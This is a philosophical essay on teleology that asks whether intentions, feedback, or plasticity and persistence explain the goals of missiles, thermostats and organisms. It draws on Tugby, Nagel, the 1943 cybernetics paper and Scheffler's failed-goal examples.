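# Can intentions explain the goals of machines and other non-living systems?

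## What is being asked when we ask what gives a system its goal?

Teleology is the study of goals, purposes and functions, and of the explanations that mention them. The word also refers to the goals, purposes and functions themselves. People constantly explain one another's actions this way, as in "she is running to catch the bus", and biologists and engineers give similar explanations of kidneys, thermostats and guided missiles. The explanation of the runner seems to be true because she intends to catch the bus, but it is much less clear what makes such an explanation true of a missile. Philosophers disagree about whether a thing can have a goal only if it or its maker has an intention.

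A missile that misses its target illustrates the problem. In June 2017 a US Navy pilot, Michael Tremel, fired a heat-seeking Sidewinder at a Syrian Su-22 from about half a mile away, and it missed. The Dupuy Institute's *New Details of Shoot Down* (2017) summarises a CNN report that the Syrian pilot had released flares, which burn hot enough to draw such a missile away from an engine. But in *'A Different Feeling'* (2017), an article on Military.com, Tremel recalls losing the smoke trail and having "no idea what happened to the missile".

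Whatever happened to the Sidewinder, it is easy to say what it was aiming at. In *Teleology* (2024), the philosopher Matthew Tugby describes a case of this kind, in which a decoy fools a homing missile but it still seems correct to say that the missile's goal was to destroy the target. Something ought to make that correct. It cannot be a hit, because the missile missed. The flight path does not help much either, because if the flare story is right, the Sidewinder spent its last moments steering towards a flare. One could point to Tremel, who meant to bring the aircraft down, to the engineers who designed the seeker, or to some state of the seeker itself, and each answer would lead to a quite different theory.

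### Goals, functions and how we find out about them

A goal, in this debate, is the state or outcome at which a system's behaviour aims, whether or not the system ever reaches it. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha uses "goal-attributing statements" for sentences that assign a goal or endpoint to something an organism does, and engineers make similar statements about machines. A function is what a part or trait is for. A thermostat's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and the function of the metal strip inside it is to gauge the room's temperature.

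Functions and goals can occur separately. Tugby points out that a coat peg has a function but is too simple to have goal-directed behaviour of its own. A whole system can also have a goal that is not a function of anything, if there is no larger system to which it contributes. Tugby holds that functions depend on goals, because an item performs a function when it contributes to a goal of some system. Others explain functions by history. On their view, pumping is the function of the heart because it explains why natural selection preserved hearts. If Tugby is right that functions depend on goals, an account of functions is incomplete without an account of goals.

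To discover the goal of an unfamiliar missile, an observer could move the target or put something in the way and see whether the missile turns. Tugby describes tests of this sort, in which an observer varies a system's situation and watches whether its behaviour changes so as to reach some suspected goal. If it does, the observer has evidence about the goal, but what makes something the goal is a separate question. Similarly, a chemist can find out that a liquid is an acid by watching litmus paper turn red, but the litmus paper does not make the liquid an acid. Philosophers say that one fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first, and the question about the Sidewinder is about what grounds the fact that it has a particular goal.

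Some theories do answer both questions in the same way. Those who modelled goals on feedback machines thought that having a goal was nothing more than showing the right pattern of behaviour, given the right mechanism. Tugby thinks they mistook evidence that a system has a goal for the goal itself.

Alexander Bird (2025), in a review of *Teleology*, separates the two questions with an example. The printed numerals on a thermostat have slipped round the dial, so that when the user sets it to 20 it heats the room to 18°C. A second thermostat of the same design, correctly printed and set to 18, also heats the room to 18°C. The two have the same powers and would behave alike in any circumstances. Yet Bird says that only the second is achieving its goal. If he is right, no test of how the two mechanisms behave could reveal the difference, because it depends on what the numerals mean to the people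 who make and use thermostats. One might reply that both devices have the goal of 18°C and the only failure is that the user did not get what he wanted. But that reply is itself a theory about what grounds a goal, and more testing would not show whether it is correct.

### Intention and intentionality

An intention is the state of a mind that is set on doing something or bringing something about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes an intention for the future (to finish an article by the end of the month), the intention with which someone acts (typing in order to write the first sentence), and doing a thing intentionally. Most philosophers of action now explain all three by a mental state of intending, but a minority, following Elizabeth Anscombe, think that intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it.

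Intentionality is the property of being about, or directed at, something. Despite the similar spelling, it is not the same as intention. Intentions have this property, but so do beliefs, hopes, fears, desires and memories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and pictures the mind as a bow whose arrows can point at different targets.

A person's belief that it will rain tomorrow has intentionality because it is about tomorrow's weather, but she does not intend anything by it. She can also want it to rain, but she cannot intend that it rain, as she can intend to go to the cinema, because she cannot bring about the weather. Zaibert (2003), in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, uses this contrast in discussing John Searle, who had himself warned that the "obvious pun" on "intention" and "intentionality" wrongly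 suggests that intentions have a special role in the theory of intentionality. The adjective "intentional" adds to the confusion because it can correspond to either noun.

Things without minds can also have intentionality, at least in a form borrowed from minds. The word "dog" and a drawing of a dog are both about dogs because speakers and artists use them to convey what they have in mind. Neither the word nor the drawing intends anything. So a missile could conceivably contain something that is, in some sense, about its target without the missile intending to hit it.

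Two further features of intentionality matter for the argument about goals. First, states with intentionality can concern things that are absent or unreal. A person can admire Sherlock Holmes, who does not exist, but cannot kick him. This feature would help explain how a system can have a goal that nobody reaches. The second feature, a connection to the mind, makes it harder to use intentionality to explain the goals of machines. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, held that all mental phenomena have it and that no physical phenomenon does. Anyone who accepts this view and attributes intentionality of its own to a thermostat must also attribute a mind to it.

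### Why anyone would want a reduction

Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether ends need minds. Plato attributed the world's order to a divine craftsman. Aristotle located ends within living things, as principles of their own development that required no planner. He called the end for the sake of which something happens its final cause. Undergraduates still learn that Descartes and others removed final causes from science in the seventeenth century, although Tugby cites scholars who find this story exaggerated.

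Suspicion of final causes survived anyway. The biologist Ernst Mayr gave four reasons for it in 1988, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists. Teleology seemed to require a special life force, to let the future cause the present, to conflict with mechanistic explanation as a result, and to attribute minds to things that have none. A theory on which the Sidewinder itself intends to hit the aircraft faces the last objection.

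The complaint about the future is that if a plant turns in order to catch the light, the later light-catching can seem to cause the earlier turning. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) gave a good reply to the human version of this puzzle in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. They wrote that when a person acts to reach an objective, her action is determined by her desire for the objective and her belief that this course is likely to bring it about, both of which she has before she acts. Reaching the objective cannot determine the action, because it may never happen.

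Replacing the future event with a desire and a belief works for people, but a Sidewinder missile presumably has neither. Tugby gives a version that does not depend on minds. A knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, and if it never cuts, there is no future cutting to cause anything backward in time. The statement about the knife's function must therefore be at least partly about what the knife can do now. The missile can likewise be explained without the future hit, but this leaves open which present or past fact explains it instead.

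A reductive analysis tries to say what it is for a system to have a goal without using any goal-involving term. It has the form "a system S has the goal G if and only if ...", with only non-teleological vocabulary after "if and only if". Such an analysis is attractive because it would let scientists keep talking about goals and functions while being able, in principle, to say the same thing in mechanistic terms. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, defended a programme of this kind. Hempel and Oppenheim sketched a small example for biological traits. Instead of saying that "mimicry serves the purpose of protecting the animal", a biologist might say that mimicry works in a way that is essential to keeping the animal alive or preserving its species. This removes the word "purpose", although they admitted that making the replacement precise "encounters considerable difficulties".

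The failures of simpler proposals show what such an analysis has to achieve. Defining a system's goal as whatever state it ends up in uses no goal-words and names something real, but it covers the wrong cases. It implies that a stone that rolls into a ditch has the goal of lying there, and that a Sidewinder that misses its target had the goal of missing. Defining the goal as whatever the system is trying to bring about may give better results, but "trying" is a goal-word, so the definition is circular. A more promising proposal is that the goal is what the system would reach if nothing interfered. Its defenders still have to say what fact about the missile or its surroundings makes it true that the missile would reach that state, and they can't define interference as whatever keeps the missile from its goal.

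So the analysis must cover roughly the right cases, avoid terms that involve goals, and identify what in the world makes statements about goals true. Tugby sets out the requirements about coverage and truth for theories of function, then raises the same points against theories of goals. He says that a reductionist cannot use "goal", "purpose" or "intention". In a companion paper, *The property of goal‐directedness* (2024), he argues that it is hard to give an analysis in terms of what a system would do without counterexamples, circularity or triviality.

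Not everyone who appeals to intentions is attempting a reduction. A philosopher might hold that the Sidewinder has its goal because of what Tremel intended, while accepting that intentions are themselves entirely purposive. This philosopher grounds the goal in intentions without reducing it to something non-purposive. The account still has to fit the cases, but the ban on goal-involving terms does not apply to it.

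### Two objections to intention

In section 3.4 of *Teleology*, Tugby discusses goals that go unmet. He gives two reasons why the cybernetic theorists, his name for those who explained goals by feedback and adaptable behaviour, cannot give the tempting answer that the creature's intention fixes what its goal was.

One worry is circularity. Tugby writes that it is "far from clear that the concept of intentionality is non-teleological", and hence far from clear that a reductive analysis of teleology may use it. The worry is natural enough in the case of intention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl* distinguishes intention from intentionality and defines an intention as an agent's "goal or purpose" in taking an action. Some philosophers of action go further and treat acting with an intention as a basic form of teleology, which they do not explain by any mental cause.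 If they are right, an analysis of goals in terms of intentions would be circular.

The other worry is about metaphor. The cybernetic theory is supposed to apply to inorganic systems as well as organisms, but Tugby says that inorganic systems do not seem to be the sort of thing that can exhibit intentionality, "except in a mere metaphorical sense". If a missile intends to hit an aircraft only metaphorically, that intention cannot make a statement about the missile's goal literally true.

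Tugby introduces the temptation with the word "intention" but states both objections with "intentionality", so each objection has two versions, one about intending and one about aboutness. Explaining goals by intending might be circular while explaining them by aboutness is not, if someone can account for aboutness without mentioning ends. Saying that a missile intends something might be a metaphor while it is literally true that a state of its seeker is about a target. Evidence for one version is not automatically evidence for the other.

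The circularity objection and the metaphor objection are also independent. Suppose a philosopher defines intention in wholly non-teleological terms, and the definition requires something like an animal's nervous system. That would answer the circularity objection, but the metaphor objection would remain because the Sidewinder would still have no intentions. Now suppose some machine literally intends things, but intending an outcome is just having it as a goal. The metaphor objection would not apply to that machine, yet a reductionist still could not use its intentions to explain its goals in non-teleological terms.

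The objections also apply to different people. If intention is a goal-involving notion, it is one in people as much as in missiles, but this is a problem only for someone who wants a reduction. The metaphor objection is a problem for anyone, reductionist or not, who looks for the intention inside the machine. It doesn't apply to the proposal that the Sidewinder got its goal from Tremel and the engineers, since they literally intended things.

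## How did cybernetics define purpose without mentioning minds?

One way to avoid both objections is to leave intentions out of the account. The best-known attempt grew out of wartime work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who were trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The device did not succeed, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that shrinks the gap between the current state and a target state. Engineers had long used this principle in steam-engine governors and thermostats. In a short 1943 paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed that it also applied to animals and people. The paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in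 animals and machines.

### A classification of behaviour

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow begin with a method in which an observer records an object's output, which is any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input, which is any outside event that changes the object. She then studies how the output relates to the input, ignoring what the object is made of and how its parts fit together. Behaviour, on this approach, is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Rosenblueth and his colleagues admit that this definition is too broad to be useful on its own, since even a stone behaves when it falls, so they divide behaviour into kinds.

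"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first classifies behaviour as active or passive according to where its energy comes from. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for its output, even if it stored that energy earlier. It is passive if the energy comes straight from the input, as with a thrown ball, or if the object controls energy that remains outside it, as a soaring bird does.

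"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) divides active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal here is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A torpedo's collision with a ship would be one such condition.

Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback. Engineers sometimes use "feedback" for any arrangement in which part of a machine's output returns as input, which can strengthen the signal in an amplifier. Rosenblueth and colleagues mean negative feedback, in which the object's current distance from its goal controls what it does next. If a target-seeking torpedo drifts to the left of a ship, signals from the ship turn it back to the right. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but involves no feedback,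 because it ends before signals about the frog's movements could reach the snake's muscles. Rosenblueth and colleagues also say that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", which seems to contradict the snake example. They probably mean that the snake needs signals from the frog at some time, such as before the strike, but not during it.

The last division is between feedback behaviour that predicts and feedback behaviour that does not. An amoeba follows a source without anticipating where it will go, while a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. The cat must predict one path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target must predict two, the target's and the stone's, and shooting with a bow and arrow requires prediction of a still higher order. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that part of the difference between humans and other mammals may be that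 humans can make higher-order predictions.

Feedback does not guarantee that a machine reaches its goal. Suppose a machine steers towards a moving light and turns too far. It then gets a stronger signal to turn back and overshoots on the other side, and the swings grow until it misses the light. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" compares this machine to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. The patient looks normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. Because the likeness is so close, the paper proposes that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. It could draw this conclusion only because it described the machine and the patient in the same terms, without mentioning a mind in either case.

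"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" ends by restricting the word "teleological" to behaviour controlled by negative feedback. This avoids the old complaint that teleology lets the future cause the present. A target-seeking torpedo turns because of its current error in aim, whether or not it later hits anything.

### What "may be interpreted" leaves open

The paper also uses four examples to dispute the view that all machines are purposeful. People design a roulette wheel precisely so that its movements will have no purpose. A clock's maker had a purpose in building it, and its movement is orderly, but it does not move towards any final condition. A gun can serve a definite purpose, but someone can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to the way it works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, however, is "intrinsically purposeful".

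People built all four machines on purpose, so the maker's purpose cannot distinguish the torpedo from the others. The verdicts can be disputed, however. Okasha (2022) mentions in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that Ernst Mayr wanted to count the workings of a clock as goal-directed.

If purposeful behaviour is whatever "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, it is harder to see how the torpedo's purpose can be intrinsic, because someone with enough imagination could interpret almost anything that way. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that the phrase might seem too vague to be useful, but they reply that the concept of purpose is based on our awareness of "voluntary activity". When a woman decides to drink some water, she chooses the purpose, and the movements follow automatically without her choosing which muscles to contract or in what order. They conclude that the purpose of a voluntary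 act is "a physiological fact" and not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. They use the same idea to explain why experiments had revealed so little about voluntary movement. A physiologist who stimulates the motor area of the brain makes a limb move, but does not set off a purpose, as the person herself would.

This answer may work for the woman, but a torpedo performs no voluntary acts. If purpose is a feature of voluntary activity, the torpedo seems to have one only because it reminds us of ourselves, so its purpose is hardly intrinsic.

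A more charitable reading distinguishes how people learn the concept of purpose from what the concept applies to. Children learn about heat by feeling warm and cold, but physicists can define temperature so that it applies to stars. Perhaps people likewise learn about purpose from their own voluntary acts, and then discover that purpose consists in negative feedback, which torpedoes also have. The end of the paper fits this reading, since it equates teleological behaviour with behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

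But this definition still needs an interpreter. Rosenblueth and colleagues define the error that controls the torpedo as the difference between its present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so someone has to pick out a final state before there is any error to measure. If the definition of negative feedback already includes "goal", using negative feedback to define goals is circular. The early debate did little to clear this up. Richard Taylor attacked the paper in 1950 and others followed, but Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observes that both critics and defenders accepted the concept of feedback on more or less intuitive grounds.

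### Plasticity and persistence

The account needed a way to identify a system's goal that did not depend on anyone's interpretation. Several writers on biology worked on this in the following decades, chiefly Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, R. B. Braithwaite in 1953 and Ernest Nagel in 1961. Nagel called the result the system-property view. It holds that a system is goal-directed because of the way its parts are organised, and that the same account applies to people, organisms that cannot intend anything, and machines.

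In his 1977 lectures, which Okasha discusses, Nagel compared this view with two rivals. The intentional view takes a person's conscious pursuit of a goal as the model for all goals. Nagel objected that it cannot make sense of the goals of simple organisms, parts of organisms such as organs, or inanimate things. The program view, which Mayr held, is that a process is goal-directed if coded instructions, such as those in DNA, control it. Nagel's main objection was that people judge that a process has a goal without observing its program, so they must base the judgement on something else, which he looked for in behaviour. Okasha finds this argument weak because, here too, the evidence that a process has a goal may differ from what gives it that goal.

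In a 1945 chapter, reprinted as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, the biologist E. S. Russell had already described the characteristics of goal-directed activity in organisms, including persistence in the face of difficulties and the use of alternative means to the same end. He used words such as "goal" and "end", so he did not reduce goal-directedness to other terms. The system-property theorists tried to describe the same facts without such words.

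They used two notions, which Tugby defines in terms of an "outcome", meaning simply any state of affairs that might come about:

- A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes.
- A system is persistent with respect to an outcome if, when disturbances within a certain range occur, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome. A disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate.

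A falcon placed anywhere in a field will head towards nearby prey, so its behaviour is plastic with respect to catching prey. If the prey runs or a tree is in the way, the falcon changes its flight, so its behaviour is also persistent. A homing missile behaves in much the same way when its target turns. On this theory, a system's goal is the outcome with respect to which it is plastic and persistent. The definitions of plasticity and persistence don't use the word "goal" or any synonym for it, and whether the missile would still reach an aircraft that turns does not depend on how anyone interprets the missile's flight.

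Nagel's favourite biological example was the water in human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. As Bedau describes in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When someone drinks or sweats, both rates change, which brings the concentration back towards 90 per cent. The person need not intend this or know about it.

### Nagel's definition and a thermostat

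Nagel also gave a formal version, which Tugby sets out step by step. S is the system, E is its environment and G is a state that S is in or could be in. S has parts A, B, C and so on, whose states affect whether S is in G. Each part has a state variable (Ax for A, By for B and Cz for C), and the overall state of the system at a given time is the combination (Ax, By, Cz, ...). Nagel adds a variable Fw for the state of the environment where that matters.

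Suppose a system S is in state G at time t0. A *primary variation* is a change in one variable that would take S out of G if all the others stayed the same. S is "directively organized" towards G if, when a primary variation occurs, other parts of S change so that at a later time t1 it is still in G or returning to it. The definition does not specify a mechanism. No system can compensate for every possible change, and the range of primary variations for which S can compensate may be wide or narrow.

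For example, suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20°C, and it turns the heating on when the room falls below 19°C and off when the room rises above 21°C. S consists of the air in the room, the thermostat's switch and the heater. G is the state in which the air is between 19°C and 21°C. The environmental variable is the rate at which the room loses heat to the outside.

With the window shut, the room loses 1°C an hour. The heater adds 5°C an hour, so the room gains 4°C an hour when the heater is on. If these rates are constant between 19°C and 21°C, the room takes two hours to cool from 21°C to 19°C and half an hour to warm up again, so the heater runs for a fifth of the time.

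At noon the room is at 20°C, the heater is off, and someone opens the window. The room now loses 3°C an hour. On its old timetable the heater would add only 1°C an hour on average, and the room would soon be colder than 19°C, so opening the window is a primary variation. But when the room reaches 19°C at 12:20, the metal strip in the thermostat closes the switch and the heater comes on. The heater adds 5°C an hour while the window lets out 3°C, so the room warms by 2°C an hour and reaches 21°C at 1:20. The heater then goes off, the room takes 40 minutes to cool to 19°C, and the cycle repeats. The heater now runs three-fifths of the time instead of one-fifth, and the temperature stays within the same limits as before.

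This thermostat can compensate for any heat loss of less than 5°C an hour. If someone opens all the windows in January and the room loses 6°C an hour, the heater will run continuously and the room will still get colder. The thermostat also cannot counteract a heatwave, because it cannot cool the room. The system is plastic as well as persistent, since a room that starts at 15°C warms up to the right temperature and one that starts at 25°C cools down to it.

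On Nagel's view, we can say that the heating came on at 12:20 to keep the room warm, or that it came on because the strip had cooled and closed the switch. He thought these explanations differ only in emphasis, since the first draws attention to what the process leads to and the second to the conditions that produced it.

The thermostat's history is irrelevant on the system-property theory. Tugby notes that a system that arose by accident could still be goal-directed if it had the right organisation, and that a device could be organised towards an outcome its designer did not want. The numerals on the dial are also irrelevant, so the theory conflicts with Bird's view of the thermostat whose numerals have slipped. That thermostat's behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to 18°C, so on this theory 18°C is its goal, and it is achieving it.

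Choosing G is also difficult. By keeping the air between 19°C and 21°C, the thermostat keeps the curvature of its metal strip within certain limits just as persistently, but nobody would call that the goal of the heating system. Nagel required G to be "distinctive" of the system, which may rule out the curvature. But the theorist then has to say what makes a state distinctive without relying on what the people who installed the heating wanted.

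### Marbles and pendulums

The best-known counterexamples are much simpler than a thermostat. If someone pushes a marble at the bottom of a bowl, it rolls up the side, rolls back, and eventually comes to rest where it began. It returns after a push in any direction, so it is plastic, and after any push too weak to send it over the rim, so it is persistent. A pendulum also returns to its lowest point after a gust of wind disturbs it. It seems odd to say that either has a goal. Nagel agreed, and Bedau quotes his argument that if every process that restores an equilibrium were goal-directed, the term would apply to "well nigh all processes" and would be superfluous.

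Nagel's solution, which he took from Sommerhoff, was to also require that the relevant variables be independent, or "orthogonal". This means that, within limits, the value of one variable at a given moment does not restrict the values of the others at that moment. The marble does not meet this requirement because, under the laws of motion, its distance up the side of the bowl determines the force that pulls it back.

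Nagel contrasted this with the Watt governor, a device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. The engine spins the governor's weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms spread outwards and reduce the flow of steam, which slows the engine down again. While the governor is connected, the spread of its arms depends on the engine's speed. If someone disconnects it, any speed is compatible with any spread, because no law of nature links the two. The thermostat passes the same test, because if someone cuts the wire between the switch and the heater, the heater can be on or off at any room temperature.

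Bedau tries several ways of making the requirement precise and tests most of them on modified pendulums. If it means only that at least two independent variables must govern the system, a pendulum hung from a rubber band meets it, because air temperature changes the band's length and varies independently of gravity. But nobody thinks that replacing string with rubber gives a pendulum a goal. If it means that two independent forces must restore the system to its original state, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath meets it, because both gravity and magnetism pull the bob back. This pendulum seems no more goal-directed than the first. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated as well rules out the magnetic pendulum, but it also rules out the system that regulates water in the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond only to the blood and not to each other.

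A further requirement, that the disturbing forces be independent of the restoring forces, would exclude nearly everything, because the two must balance in any goal-directed system that is working properly. Nagel concluded that the balance must come from the system's structure, as it does in the governor, and not from the laws of nature alone. Bedau replies that the marble depends on structure too, since it no longer returns if someone smashes the bowl.

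I think Nagel has a partial answer here.

The spread of a disconnected governor's arms can still vary freely, whereas a smashed bowl no longer exerts any restoring force that could vary. But this doesn't help with the pendulum and the magnet, because the magnet still has a strength and a position after someone takes it away, and these are compatible with any position of the bob.

Bedau concludes that the marble and the pendulum are not goal-directed because their behavior lacks value. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and a governor is good for the people who use the engine, but usually nobody benefits when a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. If an animal had a marble and bowl in its body as an organ of balance, the marble would roll in the same way, but it would be part of a goal-directed system. For machines, this proposal makes goals depend on people's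 interests, though not necessarily on their intentions. The system-property theorists had hoped to explain goals without either.

Other defenders of the theory, including Frederick Adams in 1979, returned to negative feedback. A thermostat has something like a sensor, which controls the heater, and the heater's heat affects the sensor. A marble has no sensor and no such loop. Tugby thinks that requiring feedback fits well with Nagel's requirement, since it is hard to think of a negative feedback system whose variables are not independent in Nagel's sense. Feedback would then be one way for a system to gain the independence that Nagel required.

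The 1943 classification also excludes the marble because its behaviour is passive. The energy that makes it roll all comes from the push, whereas the thermostat's heater has its own supply. Rosenblueth and colleagues looked for purpose only within active behaviour. But they also classified a bird's soaring flight as passive, and a bird that soars in search of food surely has a goal, even though the energy that keeps it up comes from the air.

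### Is it a matter of degree?

A different response is to accept that the marble has a goal, but only to a very small degree. Braithwaite and Nagel already allowed that plasticity and persistence come in degrees, because some systems can compensate for a wider range of changes than others. In a 1950 paper, Rosenblueth and Wiener seemed content to count a magnetic compass and even a weighted roulette wheel as goal-directed. More recently, Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock have developed the idea of degrees further. The marble compensates for pushes as long as it stays in the bowl, but if someone puts it on the table, it will not return. A homing missile can compensate in a far greater variety of situations.

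Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree partly answers Nagel's worry that the term would become superfluous. Everything has some mass, but "mass" is still a useful word because things have different amounts of it. The comparison works only if there is a way to measure degrees of goal-directedness, and the range of variation a system compensates for is not obviously such a measure. The thermostat in the example compensates for changes in a single variable, the rate of heat loss, and only up to 5°C an hour. A marble in a deep bowl compensates for pushes of many strengths from every horizontal direction. It is unclear whether the thermostat's range is wider, or even how to compare a range of heat losses with a range of pushes. If the marble's range were wider, the theory would wrongly rank the marble as more goal-directed, and a defender would have to explain why the thermostat's kind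 of variation should count for more.

Bedau would reject the proposal for another reason. He thinks that systems with goals differ in kind from systems that merely behave as if they had them, so making a pendulum more complex could never make it goal-directed. He imagines hanging one pendulum from another, powering a magnet from a distant waterfall, and making the length of a rubber band depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The resulting system is very complicated but still seems to have no goal.

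Nagel was less confident about the distinction than his definition suggests. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012) quotes a 1961 passage about pre-Newtonian physics, when people regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed because they believed these had natural places. As knowledge of physical mechanisms improved, some systems that had counted as teleological no longer did. Nagel therefore thought it was an open question whether the distinction between systems with goals and systems without them always has an objective basis. Okasha takes this doubt further. He points out that the growth of an embryo, the migration of a salmon and the running of an engine work in quite different ways, and that we learn nothing about how the others work by studying one. Unless they turn out to share something internal, such as a state that represents the goal, he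 thinks they may be united only by reminding us of a person trying to do something.

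## Why do failed goals make intention look necessary?

A person can try to do something and fail, and so can a salmon that dies on its way upstream. The simplest version of the system-property theory has difficulty explaining such failures because it identifies a system's goal with an outcome that systems of its type regularly reach. The critic Lowell Nissen called this a "trial and success" theory and complained, in a passage that Tugby quotes, that it leaves out "the large amount of behavior directed to goals never reached".

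Richard Taylor raised the problem of failed goals in 1950, and Israel Scheffler developed it in a 1963 book with examples that writers still use. Defenders of the theory cannot dismiss failure as rare. Babcock and McShea (2022), who are sympathetic to the theory, hold that an explanation is teleological only if things could have turned out otherwise.

### Missed targets and missing ones

A single miss is only a small problem for the theory. Other Sidewinders have hit their targets, so an observer can attribute the goal to that type of missile, including the one that missed over Syria. According to Bedau, the theory's followers also required only that a system oscillate around its goal or gradually approach it, so a thermostat qualifies.

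Systems that fail regularly are harder for a theory based on success to explain. Suppose that every light-seeking machine of the kind Rosenblueth and colleagues described overshoots and misses on every run. We would naturally say that these machines seek the light but do it badly. Yet none of them has ever reached a light by any route, so the theory has no obvious way to distinguish them from machines that seek nothing.

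A goal may also involve an object that does not exist, as in Tugby's example of scientists who search for a non-existent element. Their behaviour cannot be plastic with respect to finding it, because nothing they do could lead to it. The difficulty is worse for anyone who defines goals by negative feedback. According to the 1943 paper, if a system is to attain its goal, "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time", and a non-existent element sends no signals. Strictly, this is a condition for attaining a goal, not for having one, and the scientists never attain theirs. But feedback also depends on the system's distance from its goal, and it is hard to see how a machine could measure its distance from something that does not exist.

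A thermostat avoids this problem. Its goal is a state of the air in the room, and that air can affect the sensor even if it has never been at 20°C. A missile's goal involves a separate object, which may have gone or may never have been there.

Biology suggests that the signals need not come from the goal. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, argue that goal-directed actions start and stop in response to markers, which are physical signs of things that matter to the organism. Blood clots in response to injury, but the platelets that form clots have no receptor for injury. A short amino acid sequence in the protein collagen activates them, and they reliably meet collagen when a vessel is injured. A marker can occur without the thing it marks. Heat could similarly be a marker for a jet engine, and a flare gives off heat without an engine.

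A heat-seeking missile can act as if a target were present when it is not, because it responds to heat as a marker for engines. This explanation doesn't mention intentions, but the seeker also responds to flares, so we still need to explain why heat is a marker for engines and not for flares. Hill and colleagues can answer that following a flare is a mistake, since they treat the distinction between correct and mistaken action as integral to goal-directedness. A reductionist would first have to explain what a mistake is without presupposing a goal.

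### A mouse or a bowl of cream?

Scheffler considered whether Braithwaite could avoid these problems by no longer requiring that behaviour ever reach its goal. But Braithwaite had relied on that requirement to identify the goal. Suppose a cat crouches in front of a mousehole, nothing comes out, and the cat eventually walks away. It was waiting for a mouse, but its crouching fits equally well with waiting for a bowl of cream, or for any of indefinitely many other things. Scheffler called this the "difficulty of multiple goals".

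On the system-property theory, the cat's history is irrelevant to whether it has a goal, even if it has caught mice at this hole before.

Tugby imagines that there were nights when his baby son cried while his parents slept through it. Nobody will ever know whether the baby wanted milk, play or a cuddle. Historians don't know what Caesar ate on most mornings either, but there is a fact about what, if anything, he ate. There is no such fact about a fictional hero's breakfast if the novelist never mentions it, and the system-property theory implies that the baby's goal is like that breakfast. If having a goal consists in behaviour that reaches an outcome, and the behaviour stops before it reaches one, nothing could make milk the goal rather than a cuddle.

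A defender could accept this result for the baby, who perhaps wanted only for the discomfort to stop. It is much harder to accept for a woman who spends an afternoon searching her house for keys she left on a bus. She is looking for her keys, even though everything she does might also fit a search for her glasses.

### Why an intention seems to settle it

Suppose instead that the cat intends to catch a mouse. Its intention is about a mouse, not cream, and this identifies one goal among the many that fit its crouching. The cat has this intention while it waits, so the intention can explain its crouching even if no mouse appears. A chemist can even intend to isolate an element that does not exist. Intentions can therefore account for missed goals, missing objects and behavior that fits more than one goal.

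The appeal to intention also fits Hempel and Oppenheim's account of human action, which explains an action by a prior desire and belief. In *Function and Teleology*, Garson gives the example of someone who exercises for her health. Even if she falls ill, she was still exercising to be healthy, because a mental representation of health helped cause the exercise.

An intention to catch a mouse identifies the mouse as the goal mainly because the intention is about the mouse, and a desire for a mouse would identify it equally well. Some cybernetic theorists have therefore proposed that the system contains an inner representation of its goal. Others have tried to explain goals without any such state.

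### What the cat would have done

Their main alternative is to use a counterfactual, a statement about what the system would have done in other circumstances. In another of Scheffler's examples, a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door. The door never opens, but if it had opened, the dog would have gone out, and perhaps this makes getting out the goal of the pawing.

Andrew Woodfield observed in 1976 that the system-property theory needed counterfactuals, an idea already partly implied by persistence. Nagel himself wrote about how the kidneys would have responded if the blood had contained more water.

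Tugby applies the proposal to the cat. A cat crouching at a hole has the goal of catching a mouse if and only if it would catch one, by persistent means, if one came out. "By persistent means" implies, for example, that the cat would chase the mouse if it ran. The condition after "if and only if" contains no goal-word, and it can hold even if no mouse ever comes. For the Sidewinder, the corresponding condition is that it would have hit the Su-22 without the flares.

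The proposal is hard to apply to goals that nobody could reach. For example, a person may spend years trying to square the circle with ruler and compass, which is mathematically impossible, and it is unclear what she would do if it were possible.

What a system would do can also differ from its goal in much more ordinary cases. Suppose the cat prefers salmon to mice, and its owner would put some down the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then ignore the mouse. The proposal therefore implies that the cat is not trying to catch a mouse now, but it is, since nobody has offered it any salmon yet. Similarly, the dog might paw to get out, then feel the freezing air when the door opened and decide to stay in.

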